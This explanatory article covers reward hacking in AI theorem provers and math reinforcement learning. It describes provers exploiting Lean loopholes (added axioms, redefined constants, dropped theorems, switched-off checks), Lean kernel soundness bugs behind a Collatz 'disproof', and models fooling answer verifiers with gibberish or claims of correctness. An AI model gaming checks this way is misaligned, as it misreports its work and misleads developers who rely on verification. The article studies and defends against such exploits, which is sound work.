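Fixing the bug in Lean does not retrain a model that has learned to rely on it. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on PutnamBench with Lean 4.15.0. In one condition, the model wrote complete proofs independently. In the other, a tree search proposed intermediate steps, had the model try to prove the theorem using them, and spent more attempts on branches that looked promising, partly because their proofs had compiled. They then ran the axiom report on every proof that had compiled and passed a scan for `sorry`.

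| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems with an accepted proof | Removed for `sorryAx` | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Going from 32 to 128 independent attempts added four accepted errors and only one solution that survived the audit. This is consistent with what we would expect from repeated sampling, but the counts are small and come from single runs, so a difference of a few problems means little.

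Tree search produced more accepted errors, but also more surviving solutions. At 128 attempts, the error share was about the same, 43 per cent with tree search and 44 per cent without. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the errors to the search. A search that favours branches with compiled proofs could in principle lead to more proofs that use the loophole, but these results are not evidence that it did.

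The same audit on four benchmarks found no accepted proofs that depended on `sorryAx` from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover. The loophole was open to all three models, so the DeepSeek model's training probably explains why only its proofs used it.

### The surge at step 80

*LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the March 2026 paper on Meituan's prover, reports that the pass rate on the training problems surged around step 80 of reinforcement learning. The developers found that the model was cheating. Their script, which followed existing open-source practice, checked only that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, so the model could edit everything around the theorem.

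The developers sorted the model's tricks into nine patterns. Some replace the theorem with a trivial one or place it after the command that stops Lean from reading further. Others add what the proof needs as an axiom, or as a contradictory assumption that applies to the whole file. Several change the meaning of the problem by redefining a concept or constant it uses, or by giving Lean a false rule for when one number divides another. The rest interfere with Lean itself, through new syntax or through a marker that switches off safety checks and so permits circular proofs.

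To fix this, the developers wrote a parser that splits a file into its grammatical parts, compares them with the original problem and rejects such changes. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from the model at step 80. They then had the exploiting model from step 100 and the retrained model from step 96 each write proofs for 1,024 training problems.

| Proofs that pass | Exploiting model | Retrained model |
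|---|---|---|
| Syntax check (compiles, nothing left unproved) | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Also the check that the target is unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also the stricter check of the whole file | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The exploiting model does far better than the retrained one under the old script but far worse under the stricter check. If the stricter check is closer to the truth, the old script is a hackable reward by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the exploiting model is ahead on the proxy and behind on the true goal.

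The old script would have accepted 999 of the exploiting model's proofs, but 713 of these (71 per cent) failed the stricter check. For the retrained model, 203 of 702 such proofs (29 per cent) failed. That model had trained under the new reward for only 16 steps, starting from a model whose pass rate was already rising sharply. More training might have lowered the share further.

Neither percentage is the exact share of errors, because a file with a forbidden but harmless addition can still prove the theorem, and a trick outside the nine patterns could go unnoticed.

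In May 2025, Chris Bailey, a Lean user, asked whether DeepSeek's bug had made the model worse or had only made its reported results wrong. The comparison helps with this question too. Meituan's retrained model wrote 213 more proofs that passed the stricter check, so the loophole seems to have left the exploiting model worse than it could have been. Without the same test on the model from step 80, we can't tell whether the exploiting model lost some of its ability to write valid proofs or merely failed to improve.

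### Which check closes which loophole

Replay adds a check beyond reading Lean's messages and asking for an axiom report. A program called lean4checker takes the compiled file and sends its declarations through the kernel again in a separate process. This defeats code that has added a theorem to Lean's records without a kernel check. But replay alone would have missed DeepSeek's faulty proofs, because their theorems were absent from the records and so could not be replayed.

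The other repair is to compare the compiled submission with a compiled target. SafeVerify, which a Lean user wrote before the DeepSeek case, takes two files: one states the target theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the other contains the submission. It replays the submission, looks for a theorem with the target's name, checks that the two statements agree after elaboration, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. In one test, a user redefined the square root to return its input unchanged, then "proved" that √2 = 2. SafeVerify rejected the file because the elaborated statement used the redefined function instead of the original square root. It also rejected DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof, reporting that the theorem was not in the submission.

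The table below combines Rute's account with the tests that Jiang and colleagues discuss.

| Loophole | Lean's messages | Axiom report | Replay | SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` written openly | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| Added axiom | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| Theorem silently dropped (DeepSeek) | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| Symbol with a changed meaning | missed | missed | missed | caught |
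| Theorem added without a kernel check | missed | not reliably | caught | caught |

The axiom report can itself have bugs. While investigating the DeepSeek proofs, Zhu found that on Lean 4.19.0 the report could list no axioms for an unfinished theorem. Lean still printed an error, so a script that also checked Lean's messages would have caught the problem.

Rute argued in May 2025 that Lean needed an official tool like SafeVerify, and that its developers should treat any failure of it as seriously as a kernel bug. Comparator now fills this role. *Eureka* (2026) credits it to the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say comparator does not address the `apply?` bug, but this seems too pessimistic. SafeVerify caught the bug because the target theorem was missing from the compiled submission, and any tool that looks for the theorem there should do the same.

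Comparator also rejects proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a calculation by running compiled code and records the result through an extra axiom. Faults in compiled code have let people prove false statements this way. The rule excludes some valid proofs too, such as an example in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that uses the tactic to confirm that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. In training, losing these proofs matters little, because the model can learn to do the calculation in a way that the kernel checks.

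Stricter checks also take time, and Bailey thought a full replay would be too slow for a training loop. However, a script needs to run the slow check only on files that have passed the faster ones. Services built for training now offer strict checking on a large scale. *AXLE* (2026), which describes one of them, stresses that each request must run in isolation, so that a malformed file cannot corrupt later checks on the same machine. Isolation also protects against deliberate tampering, since Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles and could in principle alter the checker.

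### Intent or selection

People who saw the DeepSeek proofs disagreed about what had happened. Zhu first thought the faulty proofs combined `apply?` with the other error by coincidence. He changed his mind when he found that the cardinal-number results, which had no obvious place in these problems, triggered exactly the error needed to hide the failure. The small model used these results often, which makes coincidence unlikely, but a model can exploit a bug systematically without any knowledge that the bug exists.

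Selection is enough to produce such a habit. Suppose that a loophole turns up by chance in one attempt in a million. At 8,192 attempts per round, the chance that it turns up at least once in 100 rounds is about 56 per cent. DeepSeek's training algorithm then favours rare successes. It compares each proof's reward with the average for the same problem and, in the algorithm's usual form, divides the difference by the standard deviation. If a fraction *p* of the attempts at a problem succeed, each success gets a weight of

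√((1 − *p*)/*p*)

This weight is 1 when half of the 32 attempts succeed and √31, or about 5.6, when only one does. Training therefore strongly reinforces a lone accepted proof of a hard problem, whether or not the proof is valid.

A loophole has to turn up at least once before training can reinforce it, and some never will. The calculation therefore suggests a weaker claim than that of Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who write that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward." Rute also stresses that by "reward hacking" he does not mean a conscious plan.

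The small DeepSeek model wrote no reasoning before the proofs in question, so there is no text to check for evidence of a plan. Vamshi and Yang found that it occasionally tried the same pattern on three other benchmarks, where it never produced an accepted error. This looks more like a fixed habit than a response to a particular checker, though a poor plan could fail in the same way.

The Meituan model is harder to judge. It used a wide range of tricks, and some of them, such as adding a plainly false axiom, are well-known ways to make Lean accept anything. A model trained on a lot of Lean code has probably seen them discussed. It may have drawn on knowledge of how the checker works, but selection could equally have favored these tricks one at a time. The paper's examples contain comments such as "Secretly change the theorem's proposition", but the developers present the examples as demonstrations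 of the patterns on a single problem, so the comments are weak evidence of how the model reasoned.

Written reasoning can provide better evidence, as it did for the OpenAI model that planned to make its check pass everything. Another approach is to give a model the same problems twice, describing a weak checker the first time and a strict one the second, and grade both sets the same way. A fixed habit should appear about equally often in both sets, whereas a model that takes the checker into account should cheat less when it expects the strict one. Such a model is also more likely to look for a new loophole after developers close the old one.

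## Errors in the kernel and the software under it

Tools such as SafeVerify and comparator make sure that Lean's kernel has checked a complete proof of the target statement. They still rely on the kernel's result, and the kernel can have bugs. It also depends on a compiler, a memory manager and a library for arithmetic with large numbers, and a fault in any of these can change the result.

### Why the kernel is small

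In the late 1960s the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn started Automath, one of the first systems for checking proofs by computer. Lean and Rocq satisfy the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof assistant to write out every proof in full, in a language so simple that a small, independently written program can check it.

Isabelle and HOL Light use a design that goes back to Robin Milner. They treat "theorem" as a protected type in the programming language, and only the kernel's functions, which apply the basic rules of logic, can create an object of that type. This design keeps faulty tactics from producing invalid theorems, and the system doesn't need to store proofs.

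A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept something that does not follow from its axioms. People usually demonstrate one by getting the checker to accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Every other statement then follows:

```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (oops : False) : P :=
  oops.elim
```

A kernel that accepts one proof of `False` will also accept a proof of any conjecture, and of its negation. To prove *P* from an object of some type, one has to cover each way of constructing such an object. There is no way to construct an object of type `False`, so a proof of *P* from one has no cases to cover and is already complete.

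A kernel bug does not invalidate proofs that don't rely on it, and anyone can confirm that these proofs are valid by running them through a repaired kernel. An inconsistency in the axioms would be much worse, because no change to the program would remove it.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted "disproof" appeared on 25 July 2026. It contained no `sorry`, and the official kernel wrongly accepted it. In a postmortem, de Moura traces the error to the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types.

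The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to construct its members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. If a tree consists of a node and a list of smaller trees, the definition is nested, because the type of trees appears inside another type, the type of lists. The kernel creates an auxiliary type for lists of trees and defines it together with the type of trees.

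Some types have a parameter that none of their constructors use. The kernel dropped this parameter when it created the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for the parameter. Kumar's file supplied an expression that violates Lean's typing rules, and this was enough to derive `False`.

Ordinary Lean code cannot trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the same expression and rejects it. Kumar's file used metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean processes the file, to send the faulty definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming in Lean, which de Moura considers misguided because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject faulty definitions without the elaborator's help.

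On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it, which led to the one-hour fix. Comparator would not have stopped the exploit, according to The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*.

The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When a proof extracted a component from a structured object, nanoda did not check the name of the type that the component was supposed to come from. One proof could easily use both bugs, because the official kernel ignored the skipped expression, which could therefore be anything that would get past nanoda.

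The current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof, because Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug and the fix came a week before the report on the official kernel. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's kernels, suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

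### More kernel bugs that summer

Other discoveries that summer fit Breitner's explanation. Three days before Kumar's publication, Lean's developers had released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* explains that exploiting the bug required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was therefore safe from this bug.

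After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI system to look for more mistakes in the kernel. De Moura reported on 1 August that the developers had fixed everything Selsam found and that nanoda had caught all of it. Three weeks later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* described two more ways to derive `False`, one of which nanoda had accepted.

Nanoda caught the bug in how the kernel reused earlier comparisons. To check a proof, the kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. It sometimes misses an equality, which is normally harmless because it only makes the kernel reject a valid proof. But the kernel also stored its results and combined them. If it had found that *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, it treated *a* and *c* as equal, even where comparing them directly would have failed. The result therefore depended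 on the order of the comparisons. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this, using definitions whose parts relied on opposite results.

The bug that nanoda shared concerns proof irrelevance, Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same statement are equal. This rule is safe only if data can't be extracted from a proof. Suppose a statement had one proof containing the value "true" and another containing "false". The two proofs would be equal, so extracting the value from each would show that true equals false. The kernel is supposed to block the extraction, but when it could not fully simplify an expression, it could fail to identify the expression as a statement and so allow the extraction. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* records a proof of `False` that uses this bug, which the official kernel accepted in versions from 4.28.0 to 4.33.0. Most independent kernels in the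 arena, including the current version of nanoda, reject it.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), two days after the Collatz fix, that he knew of no independent checker that had ever caught a soundness error a kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. By 1 August nanoda had caught such errors, but these are limited counterexamples because researchers had constructed the exploits to test the kernel and nobody had presented them as proofs of a theorem.

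Paulson's objection to what the kernel contains is harder to answer. The kernels of Lean and Rocq have built-in rules for inductive types. In Isabelle and the HOL systems, the kernel needs only a few basic principles, and programmers use these to construct inductive types and recursive functions outside it. A mistake in such a construction cannot produce a contradiction. The work is tedious, "like breaking rocks", but it leaves fewer places for a soundness bug. For people who care mainly about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write.

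### The record of other proof assistants

Every major proof assistant, including HOL Light, has had soundness bugs. The Coq developers keep a public list, under the system's old name, of critical bugs since version 8.0. A package called Falso used one of these bugs to prove `False` in version 8.4. As ecosyste.ms shows, a user who loaded Falso could prove any statement, and Coq's list of the axioms behind the proof would be empty.

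A more recent bug in Rocq left one of the kernel's checks off when it should have been turned back on. A type that contained all types, including itself, would lead to a contradiction, so Rocq arranges types in levels called universes and checks that definitions respect the order. Users can turn this check off within one module of a file. According to OSV's *CVE 2026 72714*, closing the module restored the main setting but not the kernel's copy. Rocq then reported that the check was on, but the kernel still accepted definitions that violate it, and a known paradox gave a proof of `False`.

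Isabelle's best-known problem was that its check for circular definitions could miss a circle that ran through a new type. Suppose a user declares a constant *c* that is either true or false, and creates a type *T* whose members are the values "true" and *c*. The user then defines *c* as the claim that *T* has two different members. If *c* is true, *T* has only one member, so *c* is false. If *c* is false, *T* has two members, so *c* is true. TU Munich's *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* provides a patch for the 2014 version and a proof of `False` that the patch blocks.

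Bugs like these used to do little damage. In a mailing-list exchange that Schmalz (2012) started, Paulson wrote that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug, though he had seen much spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. His experience was good evidence at the time, because people who want to prove a theorem almost never write the strange definitions that trigger such bugs. It is weaker evidence about a search rewarded for proofs the checker accepts, because nothing steers such a search away from strange definitions. His point about models and axioms still holds, as the misformalizations in Lean's benchmarks show.

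### Below the kernel

A correct kernel can still give a wrong verdict if the software that runs it is faulty. Lean programs, including the official kernel, use a runtime, which manages memory and performs basic operations while a program is running. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which Claude fed random and malformed inputs to a compression program that AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. In about 106 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in the runtime.

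The error is an integer overflow. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, and it calculates this sum modulo 2⁶⁴. If a program requests 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program can then write far past the end of them and overwrite adjacent memory. The post does not derive a false theorem from this error.

In August, Lean's developers fixed a runtime bug that an attacker could have used to prove `False`. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none remain. The counter has 32 bits, and a program could make it overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The runtime would then free memory that the official kernel was still using. Nanoda was not affected, because it does not use Lean's runtime. The release that fixed the bug also requires a newer version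 of GMP, the library Lean uses for large numbers, because older versions have bugs that can, in rare cases, produce incorrect results.

A proof that uses `native_decide` runs compiled code, so the compiler becomes part of the trusted base. After Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. It relies on a function that extracts part of a text. If the starting position is extremely large, the function's logical definition returns an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The ordinary evaluator therefore proved that the result was empty, `native_decide` proved that it was not, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction.

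The kernel correctly derived the consequences of the axiom that `native_decide` had added, and the axiom report lists that axiom. The Trail of Bits researchers found the mismatch while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after it was reported and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

### More kernels, and kernels with proofs

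Checking a proof with several kernels helps to the extent that their bugs are independent. Suppose a search has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a usable bug in any one kernel, made up of a 3 per cent chance of a flaw that all kernels share and a 7 per cent chance of one particular to that kernel. If a single proof can combine separate bugs, as Kumar's did, the chance of fooling two kernels is about 3.5 per cent, and the chance of fooling five is about 3 per cent. The real figures are unknown, but Lean's kernels do share flaws. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean copied the official kernel's treatment of inductive types, including the Collatz bug.

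With Lean4lean, Carneiro wants not only to provide a second checker but also to formalize Lean's type theory and prove that the kernel implements it correctly. In July 2026 the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the bug was. De Moura thinks that trying to complete this part would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the verification to take a few more months. In early December, *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reported a rumour that AI had finished the underlying theory but that nobody had published it yet.

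Meanwhile, under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a kernel called con-leche in Lean and proved that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Every accepted theorem is true in such a model and `False` is not, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`. The proof rules out ordinary programming mistakes in the kernel. Con-leche can also check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Lean users turned to con-leche to check it.

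The consistency proof for con-leche does not cover the compiler and runtime that turn its code into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the kernel into Rust and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Comparing the two kernels would not reveal an error in their shared algorithm, but the consistency proof covers that algorithm. A compiler bug that affects one kernel is very unlikely to affect the other in the same way. De Moura describes a command that checks a proof with every kernel that comes with Lean, and with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory.

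De Moura writes that the current method of passing proofs to external kernels does not scale to projects as large as Anthropic's, which has 13 million lines. One recent Lean project has more than 50 million.

### What a consistency proof has to assume

A kernel with a consistency proof still rests on an assumption because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In the sketch of the first theorem, the sentence *G* holds exactly when the system *F* does not prove *G*, and a consistent *F* does not prove it. *F* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If *F* also proved its own consistency, it would prove *G*, which a consistent *F* cannot do. Paulson gave the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem, in Isabelle, according to the University of Cambridge's *Formalising Mathematics Using Isabelle*.

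Lean's logic is far stronger than Gödel's second incompleteness theorem requires, so if it is consistent, nobody can prove its consistency in Lean without further assumptions. Con-leche's proof therefore assumes the consistency of the set theory in which it builds its models. A proof without this assumption would not reassure a determined sceptic, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

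Hales argues for trusting Lean's logic on grounds that don't depend on its software. Set theory and type theory both developed in response to Russell's 1901 paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Zermelo's axioms don't allow such a set, and type theory makes its definition a syntax error. Given the equivalence Werner and Carneiro established, a contradiction in Lean's logic would also appear in ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. Set theorists have studied that theory for generations without finding a contradiction.

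This is a good reason to trust the logic, but the bugs of 2026 were in the software. De Moura stresses that the Collatz case was an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The official kernel checked the consistency proof of con-leche, so a kernel bug could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty proof. This seems unlikely, since the bugs in de Moura's postmortem all require metaprogramming, and anyone worried can also check the proof with nanoda.

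### Will AI systems use such bugs unasked?

People or AI systems looking for bugs found most of the ones above. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. DeepSeek's small prover is arguably an exception, but a model could trigger the bug it used just by combining one common tactic with a few library results. Random attempts are much less likely to produce a program that sends a malformed definition to the kernel. To write one, a model would probably need to know a lot about kernels and search for a flaw on purpose, which the strongest models can now do.

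Two specialists in formal verification have publicly bet 256 dollars, with the winnings going to charity. One of them predicts that within a year an AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator and withstand expert scrutiny for at least 48 hours before anyone finds a flaw in it. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss the proof during that time. The flaw can be either a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the formal statement.

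The bettor who expects this cites the money AI developers are likely to spend on training models with Lean and the tendency of reinforcement learning to produce models that cheat. He also draws on experience in computer security, where attackers have even exploited the physics of memory chips.

His opponent, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but he is betting that people will notice quickly. Exploits tend to need unusual commands that a text search can find, and they often fail when someone examines them in another way. For example, if someone writes the faulty Collatz definition as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Comparator also exports a proof as a file with no executable code, so investigators can examine it safely. He worries more about a small exploit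 hidden in a very large proof.

Only proofs that experts take the time to discuss get the scrutiny in the bet. Nobody reads the thousands of proofs that a verifier checks in each round of training, so an exploit there could earn rewards for much longer than 48 hours. A developer can reduce this risk by rejecting files that use metaprogramming and by rechecking accepted proofs with a second kernel.

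## Rewarding the right answer instead of the right argument

A Lean kernel checks the argument, but much of the reinforcement learning for mathematics uses answer matching, which rewards a correct final answer without checking the reasoning. Answer matching takes little compute, and giving credit for the reasoning as well does not always work better. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) first used a language model to give partial credit for intermediate steps, but got better results by rewarding only the final answer.

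Answer matching can reward a bad response, either because the model reached the right answer by an invalid argument or because the matching program accepted a wrong answer. The program can also reject a right answer, for instance because the model wrote it in an unexpected form. A better program can make fewer matching mistakes, but it can't detect an invalid argument.

### Right answers from invalid arguments

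Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. A model works out that 1 = 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, notices that the sums are squares, and answers 100² = 10,000. The answer is right, but three cases don't prove that the pattern continues to the 100th. The missing step is that *n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1, so adding the *n*th odd number to (*n* − 1)² always gives *n*².

The same habit fails on another well-known problem, in which every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line and no three lines meet at one point inside. With one to five points, the lines divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. This pattern suggests 32 for six points, but the correct number is 31.

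Grading by an answer key rewards the guess about odd numbers but not the one about regions, so the effect of training depends on how often guessing works. If guessed patterns give the right answer on 80 per cent of the training problems, and full derivations do so on only 60 per cent because the model makes slips, the reward favours guessing.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on final answers alone and studied its solutions that reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. They sorted 131 faults into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. In 21 cases the model generalized from a few examples. In 18 it made a convenient assumption that happened to be true, such as that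 the largest possible triangle is equilateral.

An expert could easily repair some of these faults, but not the 21 "miracle steps", in which the reasoning breaks down and a correct result then appears without justification. In one example, the task is to find all pairs of functions *f* and *g* on the positive integers that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tries two pairs, and both fail. It then writes down the correct pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without deriving it, checks it only for *n* = 1, and concludes that it is the only solution.

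Mang and colleagues investigated where such answers come from by making the model answer without reasoning and collecting its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. One benchmark was AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, where 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6 per cent of the time. The 64 answers included the correct one for 83 per cent of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent of those with other unsound solutions. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized many answers before this training, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

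Gupta and Joshi describe a simpler shortcut on a logic benchmark. The task is to infer a rule that sorts examples into classes, but the checker tests only whether the resulting labels are right. Some models trained with this check as the reward listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks.

### How often right answers have sound arguments

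In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. Both models were trained with rewards for final answers.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answer | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% |
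| OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% |

One faulty step was enough to make a solution unsound, so a harmless slip counted against it as much as a guess did. But slips alone probably don't explain why none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had a sound argument.

These figures are from June 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. At that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, where graders mark complete written proofs, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). By late 2026 AI systems had written formal proofs of famous open problems. The gap was therefore not a lasting limit on what AI systems can prove, but stronger models can still reach right answers by unsound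 arguments. Mang and colleagues gave several leading models of 2025 32 problems on which their small model had reached the right answer only by unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with unsound arguments, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with unsound arguments. The rates should be lower on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose these problems for inviting unsound solutions.

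Rewarding the argument can reduce unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained another copy of their small model with a reward model that scored each solution from 0 to 10 against criteria written for that problem. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one sound solution rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the criteria and judged the results, which could have favoured the new model, but a comparison with human judgments found no such bias. The new reward is still a proxy for soundness, and 17.6 per cent of the solutions that got full marks were unsound.

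Answer keys can also help test models that grade reasoning. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained a model to judge proofs. On one set of proofs, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23 to 54 per cent. They also tested the model on solutions to problems with known answers, where half of the solutions reached the right answer. Of the solutions it accepted, 60 per cent had the right answer before training and 63 per cent after, a difference within the noise. They suspect the model mostly learned to notice poor style, such as missing justifications, and did not become much better at judging the mathematics.

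### Shortcuts that don't show in the reasoning

A model can also write a plausible solution whose steps have little to do with how it got the answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) created such cases on purpose. In one version of the training problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checking program accepted the right answer or any negative number.

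One problem is to count the ways to arrange seven books on a shelf so that two pairs each stay together and no two of the three mathematics books are adjacent. The correct answer is 48. A model with the leaked answer in its prompt wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, although that product is 96. A model trained with the other loophole calculated 115,200 and put a minus sign in front of it.

The researchers' detection method, TRACE, relies on shortcuts usually taking less work than the real task. It cuts the written reasoning off at various points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning kept. It is 1 if the model can earn the full reward from the start, and 0.1 if the model earns nothing until 90 per cent of the reasoning is done and the full reward after that. Wang and colleagues flag a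 response if its score exceeds the model's average before training.

In one test with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1 (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged). A much larger model that read the full reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. But a high TRACE score shows only that the model could get the reward without most of its reasoning, which can also happen when the problem is easy or the model has memorized the answer. TRACE could also miss a loophole that takes long reasoning to exploit.

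### Wrong answers that the program accepts

Programs that match a model's answer against a key reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs on responses from a strong open model. At least 99 per cent of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected some correct answers because of how the model had written them. In one case the model answered 45° and the key had π/4.

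Some grading programs accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi mention one that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more, as would happen with a tolerance of one part in 10,000. Being off by one is a common mistake in counting problems, so this bug would reward real errors. But a model can hardly exploit it without almost solving the problem, which limits the harm. Loopholes that require no mathematics are much more dangerous, and Huang and colleagues found some when they tried to make answer matching less rigid.

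They sent every answer that the matching program rejected to a small language model, which decided whether the answer was equivalent to the answer key. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on this combined reward. It averaged 57.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the matching program alone.

Next they fine-tuned the small verifier on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. On answers that the matching program had rejected, the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

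In training, however, the improved verifier did worse. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark responses to 1,000 questions at each checkpoint, after confirming that it closely agreed with human annotators. The reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks for about 450 iterations. It then surged, while GPT-4o's marks eventually fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint of this run averaged only 55.6 on the benchmarks. With a different set of training problems, the best average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the matching program alone.

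The tests before training did not reveal this weakness. On ordinary answers to problems like those used in training, the combined verifier's precision was 98.6 per cent before fine-tuning and 98.3 per cent after. This is a case of extremal Goodhart, because the search found answers unlike any in the test.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of verifiers. Fine-tuning had made their own verifier more vulnerable to some of them. For example, openings that assert that the answer is correct fooled it 35.0 per cent of the time, up from 21.7 per cent. Empty symbols had already fooled the original verifier 23.6 per cent of the time, but the model trained with that verifier never exploited this. The researchers think the model was not capable enough to discover the trick.

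Chance may also affect whether a training run collapses. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the same kind of judge supplied the reward in ten runs with different random seeds. Five of the runs collapsed, and 88 per cent of the responses the judge wrongly accepted were empty.

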